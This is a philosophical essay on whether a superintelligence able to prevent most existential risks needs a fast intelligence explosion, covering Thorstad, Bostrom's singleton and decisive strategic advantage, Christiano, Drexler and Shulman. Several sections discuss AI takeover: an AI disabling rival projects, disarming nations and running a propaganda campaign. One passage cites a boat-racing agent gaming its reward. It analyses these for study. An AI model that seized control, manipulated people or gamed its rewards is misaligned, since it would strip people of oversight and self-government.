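# Whether a Superintelligence Able to Prevent Most Future Risks Requires a Fast Intelligence Explosion

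## The intelligence explosion and the hope that superintelligence will prevent future risks

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work, however long it took to build. Some of the philosophers and AI researchers who expect one hope it would be a risk-preventing superintelligence, which would foresee and stop most of the dangers that might otherwise end human history, such as engineered plagues and world wars. Critics argue that a superintelligence could prevent most future risks only if there were first a fast intelligence explosion, a period in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate and, within years at most, far surpasses human abilities.

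The claim that a superintelligence able to prevent most future risks requires a fast intelligence explosion can be true whether or not such an explosion is likely. It matters because people who accept it, but doubt that AI will ever improve itself that quickly, should also give up hope that a superintelligence will prevent those risks. If they rejected the claim, they could rule out a fast explosion and still expect a superintelligence to make the world safe, only later.

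### Good's argument and Thorstad's definition

In the mid-1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the argument for an intelligence explosion. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, it could design better machines, which could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

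Those steps don't specify a pace. A machine that took forty years to design its successor would satisfy every premise, but nobody would call the result an explosion. David Chalmers, a philosopher who restated the argument in 2010, made the timing explicit. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, summarize his version as moving from human-level AI to AI beyond that level, and then to AI far beyond it. He attaches "soon after" to each of the two later steps, absent defeaters such as a disaster, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop. Without "soon after", the argument still leads to the same machine, only later.

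The fullest definition comes from the philosopher Thorstad (2024), a critic of the singularity hypothesis. *Against the singularity hypothesis* uses a definition from a 2012 anthology, on which any singularity hypothesis specifies a quantity and claims that it will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

The quantity is the general intelligence of artificial agents. Other critics have objected that "general intelligence" is too vague to mean anything. Thorstad accepts the term for the sake of argument. He explained in an October 2025 interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, that one can replace intelligence with a bundle of a hundred reasoning tests and make the same argument. If machines then far outperform people on those tests, it is not very reassuring to hear that they aren't really intelligent.

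An intelligence explosion requires growth in intelligence that accelerates and lasts. Exponential growth, such as from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, accelerates in absolute terms because each gain is larger than the one before, but its relative growth is steady because the quantity doubles every time. Thorstad reports that most defenders of the hypothesis mean something faster, usually hyperbolic growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite date. Lasting growth is the harder requirement to meet. World population, for example, rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. But in 2019 the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

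The discontinuity requires so much growth that humanity's fate comes to depend largely on its dealings with artificial agents. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, who defend the idea of an intelligence explosion, set their minimum at a general intelligence 100 to 1,000 times the human level. Chalmers considers a machine at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Bales and colleagues raise a doubt about Chalmers's reasoning that also applies to these figures. If people can only rank levels of intelligence as higher or lower, it makes no sense to say that one level is so many times another. The figures are probably best read as meaning "very far above the human level".

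The strong singularity hypothesis is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at a sustained, accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans and human history breaks with its past. Thorstad calls this "the singularity hypothesis". The word "strong" is added here to distinguish it from various weaker economic claims, which he sets apart in a footnote and considers highly contentious but worth serious consideration.

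In *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) distinguish weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is supported by much better arguments and is nearly as worrisome for AI safety. Kirk-Giannini had earlier used a milder definition with Bales and D'Alessandro, on which there will be a period of rapid recursive improvement once AI systems can contribute to AI research. This definition requires rapid improvement, but not a rate that keeps rising through several orders of magnitude.

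In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad complained that people put "weak" in front of "singularity" to back out of what its defenders had said, and he called the weak version "an entirely different claim". He is right that it is different. But if a weak singularity were enough to produce a superintelligence able to prevent most future risks, the hope for one would not depend on the strong hypothesis, contrary to what some people hold. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson's comparison does not settle whether a weak singularity would be enough, because it concerns danger, and an AI able to wreck a civilization may still be unable to protect one for a million years.

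### Mechanism, speed, height and control

The strong hypothesis combines four things: a mechanism, a speed, a level of intelligence, and control of the future. Writers often treat them as one. *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) lists "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as terms for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. Treating the four as one is harmless for most purposes but not here, because the dispute is over whether one of them can occur without another.

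An intelligence explosion is driven by AI improving AI, and this process can be slow. Bales and colleagues point out that the improvement might depend on people. A system that is 10 percent more intelligent might give human engineers ideas for a different, better system that takes years of chancy trial and error to build. Engineers may also make some progress beyond human-level AI without AI improving AI, if they reached human level by what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that yields more intelligent systems when they develop it further.

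Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* is the other main philosophical defense of an explosion, classifies the speed of a takeoff by how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to radical superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom argues that a fast or moderate takeoff is highly likely, and both count as fast for the purposes of the conditional. A gradual route to superintelligence is one that takes decades or longer, or one that governments or companies deliberately slow down.

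How capable AI eventually becomes is a separate question from how quickly it gets there. In the LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, an entry from a forum where much of this debate took place, a "hard takeoff" differs from a "soft takeoff" only in how soon AI reaches the same limits. Thorstad's arithmetic also illustrates this, though he uses it to show that exponential growth is often too slow for an explosion. At 2 percent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold; if it doubled every two years, it would still take twenty. But even growth of 2 percent a year would produce a superintelligence after those 350 years, without anything that anyone would call an explosion.

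Growth might not continue for that long. Several of Thorstad's reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion, such as the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, also apply to slow growth. A skeptic might therefore use them to deny that AI will ever far surpass people. But that would be an argument against superintelligence at any speed, and it wouldn't show that superintelligence has to come quickly.

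A superintelligence would not necessarily control the future, although readers can easily assume that it would. In Thorstad's summary of the hypothesis, growth ends with human destiny "firmly in control of artificial agents" orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. But a superintelligence could also have no power at all and only answer questions in a laboratory. And AI systems could gain a great deal of power without such a lead in intelligence, in two ways that Bales and colleagues describe. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become very numerous and act together. People might also hand power over to AI systems because they are useful, as when a military gives AI control of its drones. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about how much control is needed to prevent risks, and whether prevention requires a single decision-maker for the whole world.

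### Why longtermists need risk to fall

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. In 1984, the philosopher Derek Parfit illustrated what is special about such risks by comparing a war that kills 99 percent of the world's people with one that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse because it would also prevent all future generations from existing, whereas survivors of the first could rebuild, even if it took them centuries.

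Longtermism is based on the same idea. Longtermists hold, at a minimum, that making the long-term future go well is a key moral priority. Strong longtermists consider it the most important feature of our choices today. Many longtermists also accept the astronomical value thesis, the claim that the best available ways of reducing existential risk today have astronomical value. They reason that if billions of years of civilization are at stake, even a small improvement in the odds of getting them is worth a great deal.

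Thorstad finds a weak point in this reasoning in his paper *High risk, low reward*. Those who want to reduce existential risk often put it very high. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate for the coming century is one in six, and participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford gave a median chance of 19 percent that humanity would be extinct by 2100. Suppose that risk stays at 20 percent in every century. Then humanity can expect to survive only about four more, and people who rescue it from this century's dangers mostly deliver it to the next century's. The billions of years drop out of the calculation. (Thorstad himself thinks the risk is a lot lower than these figures, so for him this is a problem that his opponents have made for themselves.)

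The usual reply is the time of perils hypothesis, named after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan's. *Charting the precipice*, by the research group Rethink Priorities, describes it as the view that existential risk is high now but will fall to very low levels if humanity gets through the present period. In the Into AI Safety interview, Thorstad said his opponents need the risk to fall quickly by four or five orders of magnitude and then stay that low for about a billion years. The value of the whole future is highly sensitive to the post-peril risk, which is the risk per century that remains after the fall.

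Pessimists blame the present danger on new technology, and later centuries will have more of it, so one might expect risk to rise. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considers several reasons why risk might fall instead, including that humanity will grow wiser and that richer societies will spend more on safety. He doubts that any of them can reduce risk by the required amount.

The remaining argument is about AI. Thorstad stated it on his opponents' behalf in 2022: superintelligent AI will soon arrive, and if it does not kill everyone, it will foresee dangers well enough to push existential risk very low and keep it there permanently. He added that this argument becomes more important if the others fail. In the published paper, he mentions only in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils, for example by putting civilization under the control of a single entity able to manage existential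 risks. He sets this reply aside, saying that it depends on conceptual and empirical questions too difficult to address in one paper. *Against the singularity hypothesis* does not address the argument either. The hopeful consequences it discusses are mind uploading and runaway economic growth.

Thorstad came closest to asserting the conditional in the 2025 interview with Into AI Safety. He said that anyone who credits AI with such protective powers but has no singularity story needs to explain where the powers come from, "and they're coming from a singularity story." The host, Jacob Haimes, asked whether even people who say they can do without the singularity hypothesis rely on some form of it. Thorstad agreed, but limited his answer to "the most popular argument for the time of perils."

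In the popular argument, as Thorstad describes it, AI gets so smart so fast that it can guide humanity past every danger. That argument plainly assumes an intelligence explosion, but it doesn't follow that every argument that AI will make humanity safe must assume one. Someone could argue that AI will eventually become smart enough to provide this protection without claiming that it will happen quickly. To rule that out, a critic has to show that the protection depends partly on speed, so that an AI that took fifty years to reach the same level of intelligence could not offer it.

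## The argument that preventing most risks takes a sudden rise in intelligence

The best argument that protection depends on speed is about rivals. An AI that took fifty years to become superintelligent would probably have competitors the whole way, and in a world of competing powers there may be nobody who can stop every dangerous act. An AI that got there in a week would have no equals, and could take charge before anyone organized against it. Bostrom has supplied most of the materials for this argument, although he allows for other ways of reaching the same end. It has four premises:

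1. Preventing most existential risks requires the ability to stop dangerous acts anywhere in the world, and to go on stopping them.
2. Only a singleton has that ability. (A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which may be an AI, a state or a body created by treaty.)
3. Superintelligence will lead to a singleton only if one actor gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let it dominate the world.
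4. Nobody will gain such a lead from AI unless the takeoff is fast, which here means a few years at most.

Anyone who accepts all four has to conclude that a superintelligence built gradually could not prevent most risks.

### What prevention requires

An AI that prevented most existential risks would have to meet five requirements. It would have to be able to foresee dangers and devise defenses. It would need worldwide reach, because a danger can start anywhere. It would need good goals, because an AI that can stop anyone from doing anything can also do enormous harm. Its protection would have to be more or less permanent, because longtermists are counting on something like a billion safe years. Finally, it would have to arrive before a catastrophe occurred.

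Deflecting an asteroid takes a certain level of technology, and a civilization that reaches that level slowly can deflect asteroids as well as one that reaches it overnight. The same goes for avoiding accidents. In 1954, American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute to the reaction. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses the case to suggest that an honest miscalculation in some future experiment might destroy civilization. A sufficiently good physicist would catch such a mistake, regardless of how long their training took.

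Reach is harder to achieve. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Nearly all so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful to some degree), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A government that learned of this early could close its physics departments and confiscate glass, but the secret would get out, and somebody would use it. Bostrom calls the people who would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them the "apocalyptic residual". Even a few would be enough, and threats of punishment don't deter them.

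Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls its semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals preparing something terrible, no one can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict, and people's motives vary as widely as they do now.

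Measures that reach only some people do little good. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to cause such a disaster, would reduce the risk from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many of them a disaster would take. Suppose the number is equally likely to fall anywhere between one and 100,000 on a logarithmic scale. Halving the residual helps only if the number needed lies between the new count and the old one, which is about 6 percent of the range. If one person is enough, prevention requires either reducing the residual to zero or watching everybody.

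Domestic policing would not address the dangers that states pose. Bostrom imagines a version of the Cold War in which only the side that struck first would survive, so mutual fear could push two fairly normal governments into war. Only some power above them could reliably stop it. Some dangers require both domestic policing and a power above states. If a single misuse of biotechnology could kill billions, one country that declined to monitor its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would endanger all the others.

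Bostrom claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, is skeptical that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns of the drawbacks of relying too much on governance. The hypothesis also covers more than existential risks, because Bostrom counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Humanity could suffer several such disasters and recover. A protector concerned only with existential risks could let some of them happen, and might not need total reach. But it would need total reach if one person could make a pathogen that kills everyone.

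Watching everybody may not require a superintelligence. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which each person wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. He calculates that it would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. He thinks that states could have stopped much of the threat from individuals with the technology they had in 2019, but they had no way to get every country to take part.

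In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggests that coordination matters more than intelligence. *Superintelligence 8*, from an online reading group on the book, describes his "wise singleton" as a patient, internally coordinated agency that has no opponents and is savvy about existential risks. Such an agency could eventually take over much of the accessible universe with no more than human intelligence. This doesn't quite show that people could prevent existential risks once they were united, since Bostrom includes savvy about those risks in the definition of "wise". But it does suggest that a superintelligence might contribute mainly by removing the opponents, and the speed of its rise matters for that.

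### From a fast takeoff to a singleton

Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), argues that the size of the leading project's advantage depends on how long the takeoff lasts. If a project goes from human-level AI to superintelligence in days or weeks, it will almost certainly finish before any other project starts. If the process takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side, and none will ever be far enough ahead to dominate the rest.

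How slow a takeoff can be before the leader loses its advantage depends on how far ahead the leader starts. Bostrom looked at six technology races of the twentieth century and found gaps between the first and second country of about 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for satellites, 1 for human spaceflight, 4 for intercontinental missiles and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Gaps used to be much longer (China kept the secret of silk for over two thousand years), but spying and imitation now shorten them. If AI projects are a few months to a few years apart, the leader would finish a week-long takeoff before the runner-up began its own, but in a thirty-year takeoff the runner-up would be close behind.

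In a takeoff lasting a year, the leading project might or might not get far enough ahead to stop its rivals. In an example Bostrom gives, the leader has a head start of six months. It takes nine months to get from human level to the "crossover", the point at which the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. It finishes three months before its rival reaches the crossover, and can then disable the rival's project. The result changes if the same proportions are stretched over twenty years. The leader then takes fifteen years to reach the crossover and five more to finish, by which time a rival six months behind has been past the crossover for four and a half years. A long takeoff might still end with a few weeks of very rapid progress, and the leader could then win after all, but that would be an intelligence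 explosion.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano came to a similar view in the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), another post from the reading group. He agreed that very fast changes in capability would give someone a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world, but otherwise saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional. One reason he gave was that a project with a billion-dollar budget that became a thousand times more productive would still be smaller than the world's militaries. If it grew rich gradually, he thought, governments would be more likely to confiscate its assets than to let it take theirs.

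In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) used historical analogies to argue that one project could gain a decisive advantage even in a slow takeoff. The usual objection, which he also presents, is that the rest of the world would be improving its AI too, and would surely improve faster in total than any single project. He planned to publish a stronger version of his argument but gave it up after deciding that the original "made a big mistake". So the claim that a decisive advantage requires a fast takeoff looks fairly strong, at least where the leader cannot stop its secrets from spreading.

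An actor with a decisive advantage still has to use it. The United States had a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, and eminent intellectuals, including Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann, advocated threatening or launching a first strike to keep it. The government did neither. In 1946 it proposed the Baruch plan, under which an international agency would control nuclear technology and the great powers would give up their vetoes on the matter. Stalin refused, seeing that the other members would outvote him.

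Bostrom lists several restraints on people who have a decisive advantage: they don't like to stake everything on a gamble, they observe moral limits, they fear that their own allies will overthrow them, and conquest is expensive. He argues that an AI might lack all these restraints, so a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a government to form a singleton.

That description of a protector is worrying, because people would presumably want it to have caution and moral limits, and an AI that had them might decline to take over the world. Bostrom answers that with a big enough lead, it could disarm every nation without hurting anyone, or persuade most people to disarm. He sees no clear moral objection if it then set up a fair and representative world government, though some readers will object to the "advertising and propaganda campaign" he imagines it using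 to persuade people. His answer is a problem for anyone hoping for a gradual route, because a scrupulous AI would need a larger lead than a ruthless one, and larger leads require faster takeoffs.

The last step in the argument is that a singleton would have the power to manage every other risk. Bostrom holds that a full superintelligence would excel at six strategically important tasks, which he calls superpowers: improving intelligence, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and generating wealth. Several of these would help with protection, since strategizing includes forecasting and technology research includes building surveillance systems. But all six depend on how intelligent the AI is, so a singleton run by an AI that took a century to build could have them too. The singleton's permanence doesn't depend on the speed of the takeoff either, because it comes from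 having stable goals and no rivals.

The argument therefore depends on speed only in its claim that a decisive advantage requires a fast takeoff. Bostrom's chain shows how a sudden superintelligence could become a singleton, but the argument for dependence must also show that no singleton would form otherwise. Bostrom explicitly leaves other routes open. By his definition, a singleton could be a democracy or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, and he writes that one dominant superpower would be enough for the purposes of the vulnerable world hypothesis. Countries might create a singleton by treaty, without one dominating the rest, or many AI systems might defend the world without a singleton. The second and third premises on the list, which rule out these possibilities, are much weaker than the claim about speed.

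### Thorstad's three hurdles and a benevolent AI

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad raises three difficulties for writers, such as Joseph Carlsmith, who argue that AI will destroy humanity but do not assume a singularity. Carlsmith's AI systems threaten humanity through hacking, money, social influence and access to weapons rather than through the superpowers Bostrom describes. Thorstad argues that if superintelligence emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and people have time to react, so it is harder to see how an AI could form a singleton. If the systems are less powerful, it is harder to see how they could cause an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is further off, it is harder to see why anyone should act on it today. These difficulties show that more argument is needed but do not prove the outcome impossible, whether the AI threatens people or protects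 them.

The point about rivals applies only partly to a protective AI. A hostile AI has to overcome everyone's resistance, and its chances get worse the longer people have to notice it. People who notice a helpful AI may decide to give it more to do. Bales and colleagues observe that humans might hand over power to AI systems because they are useful. That is a danger if the AI is hostile, but it could also be how a protective AI gains its reach. However, protecting is harder than destroying, because a destructive AI has to succeed only once, while a protective one has to succeed everywhere and every time, including in countries whose governments reject it.

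Rivals may also add to the dangers. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, suggest that superintelligence could lead to the discovery of a "doomsday device" that is cheap and easy to build once invented. In a slow takeoff, a dozen companies and governments could have AI capable of such discoveries for decades, with nobody able to stop them all. This is probably the best reason to think that a gradual route would prevent fewer risks, not just prevent them later. Bostrom and colleagues recommend strengthening global governance in response. They also say that it might be better to prefer paths that give some actor a decisive strategic advantage. If coordination failed, that actor could centralize control of the dangerous technology or monitor for attempts to use it.

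Part of Thorstad's case is that it is very hard to cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one. But if so, only a few actors could ever cause such a catastrophe, and a benevolent AI would need less power to protect humanity because it would have only those few to watch. A critic therefore can't easily claim both that a modest AI would be too weak to end the world and that only a vastly more powerful one could keep others from ending it. Both claims can be true only if the future contains black balls that somebody else will find and use, but that a modest AI could not use or would not have found.

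Slow emergence need not mean weaker systems in any case, and Thorstad treats the two as separate conditions.

Thorstad's objection about distance is mainly about what to do now. Safety work on today's systems may be useless for whatever replaces them, as work on rule-based expert systems might be useless for deep learning, and later generations will know more and have more money. That is a reason for people today to spend less on making a distant AI benevolent, but not a reason to think the AI would fail to protect people when it came.

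Protection has to arrive in time, so it matters how far away it is. At the 20 percent risk per century that Thorstad uses as an illustration, humanity would have an 89 percent chance of surviving a wait of fifty years and a 46 percent chance of surviving 350. But these odds depend on when the protection begins, not on how fast the AI improved beforehand. A thirty-year takeoff that began in 2030 would end four decades before a week-long takeoff that began in 2100.

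Bostrom's remarks on timing are a reason to start building a surveillance system early, though they can seem to favor a fast takeoff. He points out that states failed for decades to get rid of most of their nuclear weapons, even though everyone understood the danger, and that a new vulnerability might give only hours or days of warning. A surveillance system would take many years to build, so it would have to be in place before the vulnerability appeared. A gradual takeoff has an advantage here, since it gives states years to build the system while the AI is still improving, if they can agree to do it.

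### Whether what stops fast growth also limits intelligence

A critic can argue, without mentioning rivals, that a superintelligence able to prevent most risks requires a fast intelligence explosion. Whatever prevents the explosion may also keep AI from ever becoming that intelligent.

Whether this works depends on the obstacle. Thorstad mentions that better hardware requires new mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can make thousands of times more efficient overnight. Such a bottleneck delays improvement only until the facilities are built. He also mentions that the best circuits already use transistors only about ten times the diameter of an atom. Waiting won't remove this limit, because a transistor can't be smaller than an atom, though engineers may find some other way to improve the machines. A government might also slow AI down on purpose, but its policy isn't evidence of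 how intelligent AI can become.

The strength of the argument also depends on how much intelligence is needed to prevent most risks. Thorstad accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, and directs his argument at growth through many orders of magnitude. If an AI somewhat better than the best human forecasters, engineers and diplomats could prevent most risks with the cooperation of governments, even a fairly low ceiling on AI intelligence need not stop it from doing so. If the AI has to foresee inventions a million years ahead, the argument is much stronger.

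Even then, the argument would not show that a superintelligence has to come quickly. But people who become more doubtful about a fast explosion should usually also become somewhat more doubtful about a risk-preventing superintelligence. How much more depends on which obstacle convinced them.

### The danger of a sudden singleton

Many people would say that a sudden singleton is itself an existential risk. The best-known argument that AI will destroy humanity, which Thorstad attributes to Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, uses the same chain from a fast takeoff to a decisive advantage to a singleton, but its conclusion depends on the singleton's goals. Developers can easily give an AI the wrong goals by accident. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose designers trained it to win a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. It steered in circles collecting points instead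 of finishing the race. With a slow takeoff, people might notice such a mistake and correct it, but an AI that became all-powerful within a week would leave them very little time.

An AI that does exactly what its owners want would not solve the problem, because the owners might be a handful of people with the power to rule the world forever. Bostrom grants that a world government would create a "single point of failure". If a pernicious ideology or special interest captured the government, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live.

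Trying to create a singleton could be dangerous even if the attempt failed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a system of deterrence in which states preventively sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance, and warn that destabilizing AI developments could raise the odds of war between great powers. Bostrom himself observes that a race to superintelligence might lead a developer to launch an unsafe AI rather than lose to someone more reckless.

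The reply is that the alternative may be worse. Bostrom writes that even if a surveillance project added to the risk of totalitarianism, the risk might be worth accepting for a general ability to stop new threats. A well-intentioned project begun in calm times might also prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. For example, suppose that creating a singleton has a 30 percent chance of causing permanent disaster but ends all other existential risk if it succeeds, and that without one the risk stays at 20 percent per century. After one century, the chance of survival is higher without a singleton, at 80 percent compared with 70. But it falls to 64 percent after two centuries and 11 percent after ten, while the chance with a singleton stays at 70.

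Defenders can also try to make the singleton less dangerous. Bostrom suggests surveillance systems that operate only with the permission of several independent parties and reveal only what a decision-maker needs to know. In the comments on KatjaGrace's post, Sebastian Hagen described an AI that would have ultimate power but hardly ever use it, because it would be instructed to let human development continue normally except for blocking existential catastrophes. These designs would limit the harm if they worked, but someone would have to get them right before the takeoff, and a fast takeoff makes that harder.

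Prevention might still require a sudden singleton, even if creating one isn't worth the risk. But speed helps meet one requirement, reach, while making another, good goals, harder to meet. The comparison with an endless 20 percent risk also depends on the assumption that nothing else could lower that risk. If a slower route could give comparable protection, and gave people decades to find out what goals their AI systems actually had, there would be little reason to accept a 30 percent chance of permanent disaster.

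## How a superintelligence developed gradually could prevent risks

A gradually developed superintelligence would have to meet the same five requirements as a sudden one: enough capability, worldwide reach, good goals, permanence and arrival in time. Capability doesn't depend on speed, and good goals should be easier to get right if developers have decades to correct mistakes. Worldwide reach is the main difficulty. Several writers have proposed ways to protect the world without one AI taking it over, and most of these need less intelligence than Bostrom's singleton but more cooperation.

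### Slow takeoff

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known account of a slow takeoff. Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He expects this mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. He therefore expects that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, somebody will have built one nearly as good, and it will already have transformed the economy and the world's armies. Whoever builds the better one would then face rivals who are almost as strong.

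An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19 percent a year, several times faster than the world economy grows now. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a blog post on a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, reports that he considers "slow" a misnomer. The post compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski down safely. In Davidson's model, AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and becomes significantly superhuman within another year. Someone who expects protection from a takeoff like this is therefore still relying on a fast intelligence explosion, though not on the sudden emergence of a singleton.

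Christiano's reasoning is still useful for a gradual route, because it is about continuity and works at least as well if the process takes fifty years. It suggests that many powers would have advanced AI and none could dominate the rest. Protection would have to come from agreements between them or from defenses that work without agreement.

A world that developed superintelligence gradually would at least have weaker AI to help it prepare for stronger AI. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that a slow takeoff is on the whole more likely to go well but isn't unambiguously safer. AI would already have caused massive economic and social change before superhuman systems arrived, and governments struggling with that change might not handle the later dangers well.

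### Drexler's AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) questions the assumption that a superintelligence would be a single mind with goals of its own. Drexler argues that if developers keep building AI systems to perform tasks for people, the result will be a growing collection of services that together cover nearly everything people want done, including developing new services. The collection could perform at a superintelligent level without containing any agent pursuing a plan for the world. Translation, one of his examples, could become superintelligent and remain safe.

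In a pandemic, one service might read genetic sequences from sewage while others designed a vaccine and scheduled factories to make it. Health officials would decide what to do with the results. Each service would have a limited task, which would make it easier to check whether it was doing what people want. Drexler adds that the services could compete with and check one another. They would also arrive one by one, so governments could pay for the protective ones first.

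The services would have only as much reach as the people using them. A health ministry can't inspect laboratories in another country, however good its software is. Drexler warns that AI services could also empower bad actors and help someone build the dangerous agents that his model doesn't need. The services also wouldn't make protection permanent, because that would depend on the institutions that run them.

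Drexler's AI services could develop quickly. He expects automated research to speed up AI development, and he calls it the most direct path to an intelligence explosion. So his model is evidence that superintelligent abilities don't require a single superintelligent agent, but it doesn't show how quickly those abilities will develop.

### Shulman's seven protections

*Time of perils*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, reproduces seven reasons that the researcher Carl Shulman posted in September 2022 for thinking existential risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilization survives. He didn't say how capable the AI would have to be, so the last column below gives only a plausible minimum.

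| Protection | Danger it addresses | AI it would probably take |
|---|---|---|
| Wealth and technology that make people immune to natural disasters | Asteroids, eruptions and the like | Little beyond today's |
| Cheap detection everywhere, barriers and sterilization | Natural and engineered diseases | Little beyond today's |
| Technology that lets neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter | Famine caused by other countries' wars | Little beyond today's |
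| Cheap local production with short supply chains | Economic collapse after a disaster | Better robots and factories, but not superintelligence |
| Space colonization | Any disaster confined to one place | Better robots, but perhaps not superintelligence |
| Aligned AI that blocks misaligned AI | Hostile AI | AI roughly as capable as the attacker |
| Stable policies, such as AI police enforcing a treaty against war with weapons of mass destruction | War between states | Very reliable AI, though not necessarily brilliant AI |

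The first five protections weaken the case for total reach. Bostrom's argument for watching everybody assumes that a single person with the right weapon could devastate the world. But if buildings filtered and sterilized their air, a pathogen might infect few people no matter who released it. Even partial coverage would be enough to prevent an existential catastrophe. If only half the world's cities had these defenses, an engineered plague might still be the worst disaster in history, but the survivors could rebuild.

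Filters are less effective against hostile AI. Shulman posted his list in reply to *The discount rate is not zero*, a forum post which argued that humanity should expect to last only about another 8,200 years, partly because old threats linger and AI might start out aligned and become misaligned later. A commenter doubted that aligned AI could fend off hostile AI 99.9 percent of the time, and thought that this danger alone might leave an extinction risk of 1 to 5 percent per century.

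The reply, apparently also by Shulman, was that a rogue AI is so dangerous now because it would have room to grow. The solar system could support trillions of AI systems for every living person. Once aligned AI had been through an intelligence explosion and used up that room, a new rogue AI would have no spare energy to grow on, and AI law enforcement would vastly outnumber it. He put the remaining extinction risk at more like one in a million per century, leaving aside possibilities such as our living in a simulation that someone shuts down. At that rate, humanity could expect to survive for 100 million years, compared with 2,000 to 10,000 years at a risk of 1 to 5 percent per century.

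Aligned AI is supposed to be safe from challengers because it already controls the resources they would need. A critic could fairly point out that this argument assumes an intelligence explosion, but a civilization that took five hundred years to fill the solar system would eventually leave challengers no more room than one that took five. The slower civilization would, however, be vulnerable for centuries, because challengers could still acquire resources until the solar system was full.

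How dangerous those centuries are depends on why AI is improving slowly. If self-improvement is difficult, a rogue AI can't improve quickly either, so defenders have time to respond. If governments are holding back an intelligence explosion, anyone who breaks the rules can start one. Slow development therefore needs reliable enforcement from the beginning if it is deliberate, but may not if self-improvement is difficult.

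Shulman's "few centuries" is also a long time to remain at risk. At Thorstad's illustrative risk of 20 percent per century, humanity would have only a 51 percent chance of surviving three centuries. But several of the protections could arrive much sooner, and each would lower the risk while people waited for the others.

### Institutions that AI keeps stable

Shulman's last protection involves AI police who enforce the same treaty for billions of years, far longer than any human institution has lasted. Officials die, and their successors want different things. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman have argued that AI could remove these causes of decay. Their argument assumes artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people) but nothing far beyond it. Such systems don't age, and they can store a detailed description of an institution's goals without losing any of it. The three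 argue that if the leading powers set up an institution based on such systems and let it defend itself, it could pursue almost any goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

An institution could plausibly preserve its goals for a very long time by keeping digital copies that correct one another. Suppose it keeps eleven copies, each with a one in a thousand chance of being corrupted in a given year, and restores them all to the majority version at the end of each year. The institution loses its goals only if at least six copies are corrupted in the same year. If the errors are independent, the chance of that is about one in two million over a billion years. But errors are often not independent. A hacker might get into all eleven copies, or all eleven might preserve the same mistake.

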